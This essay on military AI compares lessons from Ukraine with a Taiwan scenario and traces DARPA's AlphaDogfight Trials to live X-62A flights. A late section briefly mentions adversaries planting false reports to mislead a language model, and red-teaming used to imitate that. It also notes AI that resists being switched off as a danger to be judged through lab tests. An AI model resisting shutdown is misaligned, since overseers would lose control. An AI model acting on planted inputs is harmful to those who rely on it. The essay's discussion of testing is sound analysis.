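Lessons about causes should transfer better than lessons about results. Jamming breaks radio links everywhere, so the case for some onboard guidance applies in any war against an enemy with good jammers. A hit rate depends on the range, the target and the background behind the target. Horowitz divides a weapon into a "truck" that carries it, a "brain" of software, and a sensor or warhead. He thinks one lesson of Ukraine for Taiwan is that the brain sometimes matters much more than the truck. That is plausible for navigation software, but recognition software trained on pictures of Russian vehicles in fields would need retraining on new pictures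 before it could find landing craft.

Some conditions around Taiwan would suit military AI better than those in Ukraine. Joshi and Horowitz thought that software looking for an invasion fleet would be unlikely to hit civilians by mistake, because few fishing boats would stay in the Taiwan Strait during an invasion. There would also be fewer alternatives to AI guidance. Drones in the Donbas can often use a fibre-optic cable instead, but the strait is well over 100 kilometres wide, much too far for the cable drones that Ukraine and Russia usually fly.

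A weapon that has to cross the strait and get through air defences costs more than an FPV drone, and Joshi wondered whether cheap consumer parts would bring the same gains for such weapons. Ukraine's experience with small aircraft is also a poor guide to underwater drones, which would have to work with much less help from people or from each other because radio hardly travels underwater.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

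One American project shows how much a laboratory result can change on its way to the field. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, started the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a simulator and ran the contest for eight teams. DARPA planned to move the software from simulation to small drones and then to full-size aircraft.

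The best entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards for good results, and adjusts itself to earn more. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the paper from Lockheed Martin's team, sets out the rules. An aircraft had no real gun but did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The damage per second was (3000 − d)/2500, where d was the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

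Heron Systems, a small company, won the tournament with an agent called Falco. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an account of the final, Falco trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents. On 20 August 2020 it won 5–0 against "Banger", an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 flying hours. Lockheed's agent, which came second, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0.

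The simulation gave the machine several advantages. Falco received its opponent's exact position and speed, with no sensor errors. Banger sat in a chair with a headset, so the violent turns did not tire him. But he had spent years obeying training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other, and he said these habits made him reluctant to take the head-on shots that Falco kept taking.

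The last fight was the closest to war because Banger looked for a weakness, as an enemy would. He dived towards the minimum altitude, which Heron's earlier agents had flown below in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had already fixed that flaw. The rules did not let Falco learn during the event, and a real enemy would have had far more than five attempts to find another flaw.

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, said at the time that the AI had won "in this limited environment" (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). Seven months later, in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), he was less cautious, calling it "not debatable" that pilots without AI would lose to an enemy who had it. His slides also quoted Defense Secretary Mark Esper, who had promised a 2024 contest between real aircraft.

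The software first flew a real aircraft in December 2022, 28 months after the final. It flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with a safety pilot on board and with simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA had saved a year or more by skipping the small drones. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulation. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it, so Esper's forecast was slightly too pessimistic.

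The Pentagon broadcast the simulated victory on YouTube but did not say who had won in the air when DefenseScoop asked (*Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024). Selective publication affects test results as well as strike videos. The best public clue came in May 2024 from Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, who flew in the X-62A and described "roughly an even fight" against an experienced pilot, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall*.

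Leaving the simulator probably explains some of the change from 5–0 to roughly even. But the X-62A also had to obey safety and training rules that Falco had ignored, and an aircraft at war would not have to obey all of them. The agents and pilots also differed, so the two results are a poor measure of how much performance falls in the real world.

Tests with real sensors came later still. In April 2026, AI agents using data from an infrared sensor flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights (D'Urso 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). This was more than five and a half years after Falco won with perfect information, and reaching a target is only the start of a fight. By September, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights within sight of its opponent, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.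 But most air combat now happens at longer range, as *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) points out. In July, a DARPA programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how AI would perform at that range (DARPA 2026).

Kendall has said these tests contributed to his decision to go ahead with drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside fighters. The Air Force awarded the first contracts to build them in June 2026, and six other companies are still competing to supply the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force wanted more than 1,000 AI-enabled aircraft, with the first in operation by 2028. Even if it meets that date, they will enter operation nearly eight years after the trials.

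The trials showed what mattered most to the Air Force, that software could learn to fly a fighter well in close combat. They provided little evidence about AGI, because a laboratory result can concern a task as narrow as a drone's. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office responsible, chose dogfighting partly because it is "a closed-world problem", and thought machines were still a long way from the judgment needed to manage a battle. According to Javorsek's slides, the teams succeeded within months, mostly with known methods and without the largest AI companies.

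### What laboratories would miss, and what combat would show too late

Laboratory tests are bad at predicting outcomes that nobody thought to test for. No image-recognition benchmark could have shown that fibre-optic cable would become the main competitor to AI guidance. Tests of language models have a similar gap. A model may summarise intelligence reports very well when the reports are honest, but an enemy who knows that a headquarters relies on the model will try to plant false ones. Researchers can imitate this by paying people to attack the model, though these attackers will have less time and less at stake than a hostile intelligence service.

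Combat has the opposite fault, because some of its evidence arrives too late to inform decisions. If a general-purpose model found a way to disable a country's communications in one strike, the strike itself would be the first combat evidence of that ability. Other dangers on Mitre's list, such as AI that resists being switched off, might never appear in battle, so officials have to judge them from laboratory tests, even imperfect ones.

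Slow adoption makes the delay worse. METR's recent measurements show time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, if a model took two years to reach a headquarters, time horizons would have doubled six times, and newer models could handle software tasks 64 times as long. An accurate study of the older model's performance in battle could then describe a model that nobody would choose to buy. The Pentagon's order to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release would greatly shorten this delay if the services carried it out.

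Waiting to see how AI develops has consequences for aircraft procurement. Joshi told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the Royal Air Force did not expect an autonomous fighter to be viable before 2040, and that countries had to decide now what to build for that date. Horowitz expected AI to improve faster than armed forces assumed, but conceded that they might be right about how long it takes to design and produce a new aircraft. A ministry that orders a crewed fighter for 2040 is implicitly making a forecast about AI. It can learn a lot about jamming and cheap weapons from strike reports from the Donbas, but it has to look at simulations and test flights for signs of what software will be able to fly by then.
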